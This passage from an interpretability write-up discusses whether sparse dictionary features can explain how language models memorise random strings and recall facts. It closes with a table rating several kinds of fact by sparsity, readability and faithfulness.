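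If developers put the same arbitrary string in thousands of files, it could be common enough for a dictionary to have a feature that recognises it, and that feature would be as readable as one for a famous person. But the model must also produce the string's next characters, which no other text would help it predict. Features for particular positions in the string would each be one line of a memorised table, with no shorter description of the whole.

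The closest measured case to recalling a random string is the recitation of memorised passages, which nearly disappeared when Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest weight directions. However, those passages were ordinary text, with grammar and meaning that a random string lacks. A dictionary can mislead even for memorised passages. For example, two kinds of transcoder gave different explanations for the recitation of a software licence.

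Another reader speculated that models might memorise some arbitrary facts through coincidences, as people do with mnemonics. For example, a person might remember that "VA==" stands for "T" in base64 by thinking of VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. If models do the same, they could look up an arbitrary fact using features that have a clear meaning but no obvious connection to the fact.

### Fact types and the three tests

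The table applies the tests of sparsity, readability and mechanistic faithfulness to each kind of fact. "Measured" means an experiment tested that kind of fact directly, "inferred" means the evidence comes from a related task or a general argument, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far addresses the question. Success with a linear map counts only as "inferred" because it shows that an attribute is present but not which units computed it.

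| Kind of fact | Sparse? | Readable? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous athlete → sport | Measured: many neurons across five layers in Pythia, but short paths in a CLT for another model | Measured: clear basketball features, mixed name features | Inferred: the model uses the feature groups, but their link to its neurons is unknown |
| Obscure athlete → sport | Inferred: probably no feature of his own | Inferred: perhaps through features shared with other players | Untested |
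| City → state → capital | Measured: a few groups of features, or 257 neurons on one prompt | Measured: a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts | Measured: swapping the state changes the capital. Untested: how the model finds the state |
| Company → chief executive | Untested | Inferred: shared features are unlikely | Untested |
| President → birth year | Untested | Inferred: features for decades are possible | Untested |
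| Personal name → likely religion or birthplace | Untested | Inferred: shared features are likely | Untested |
| Random string | Untested | Inferred: at most, features for the string and positions in it | Untested |
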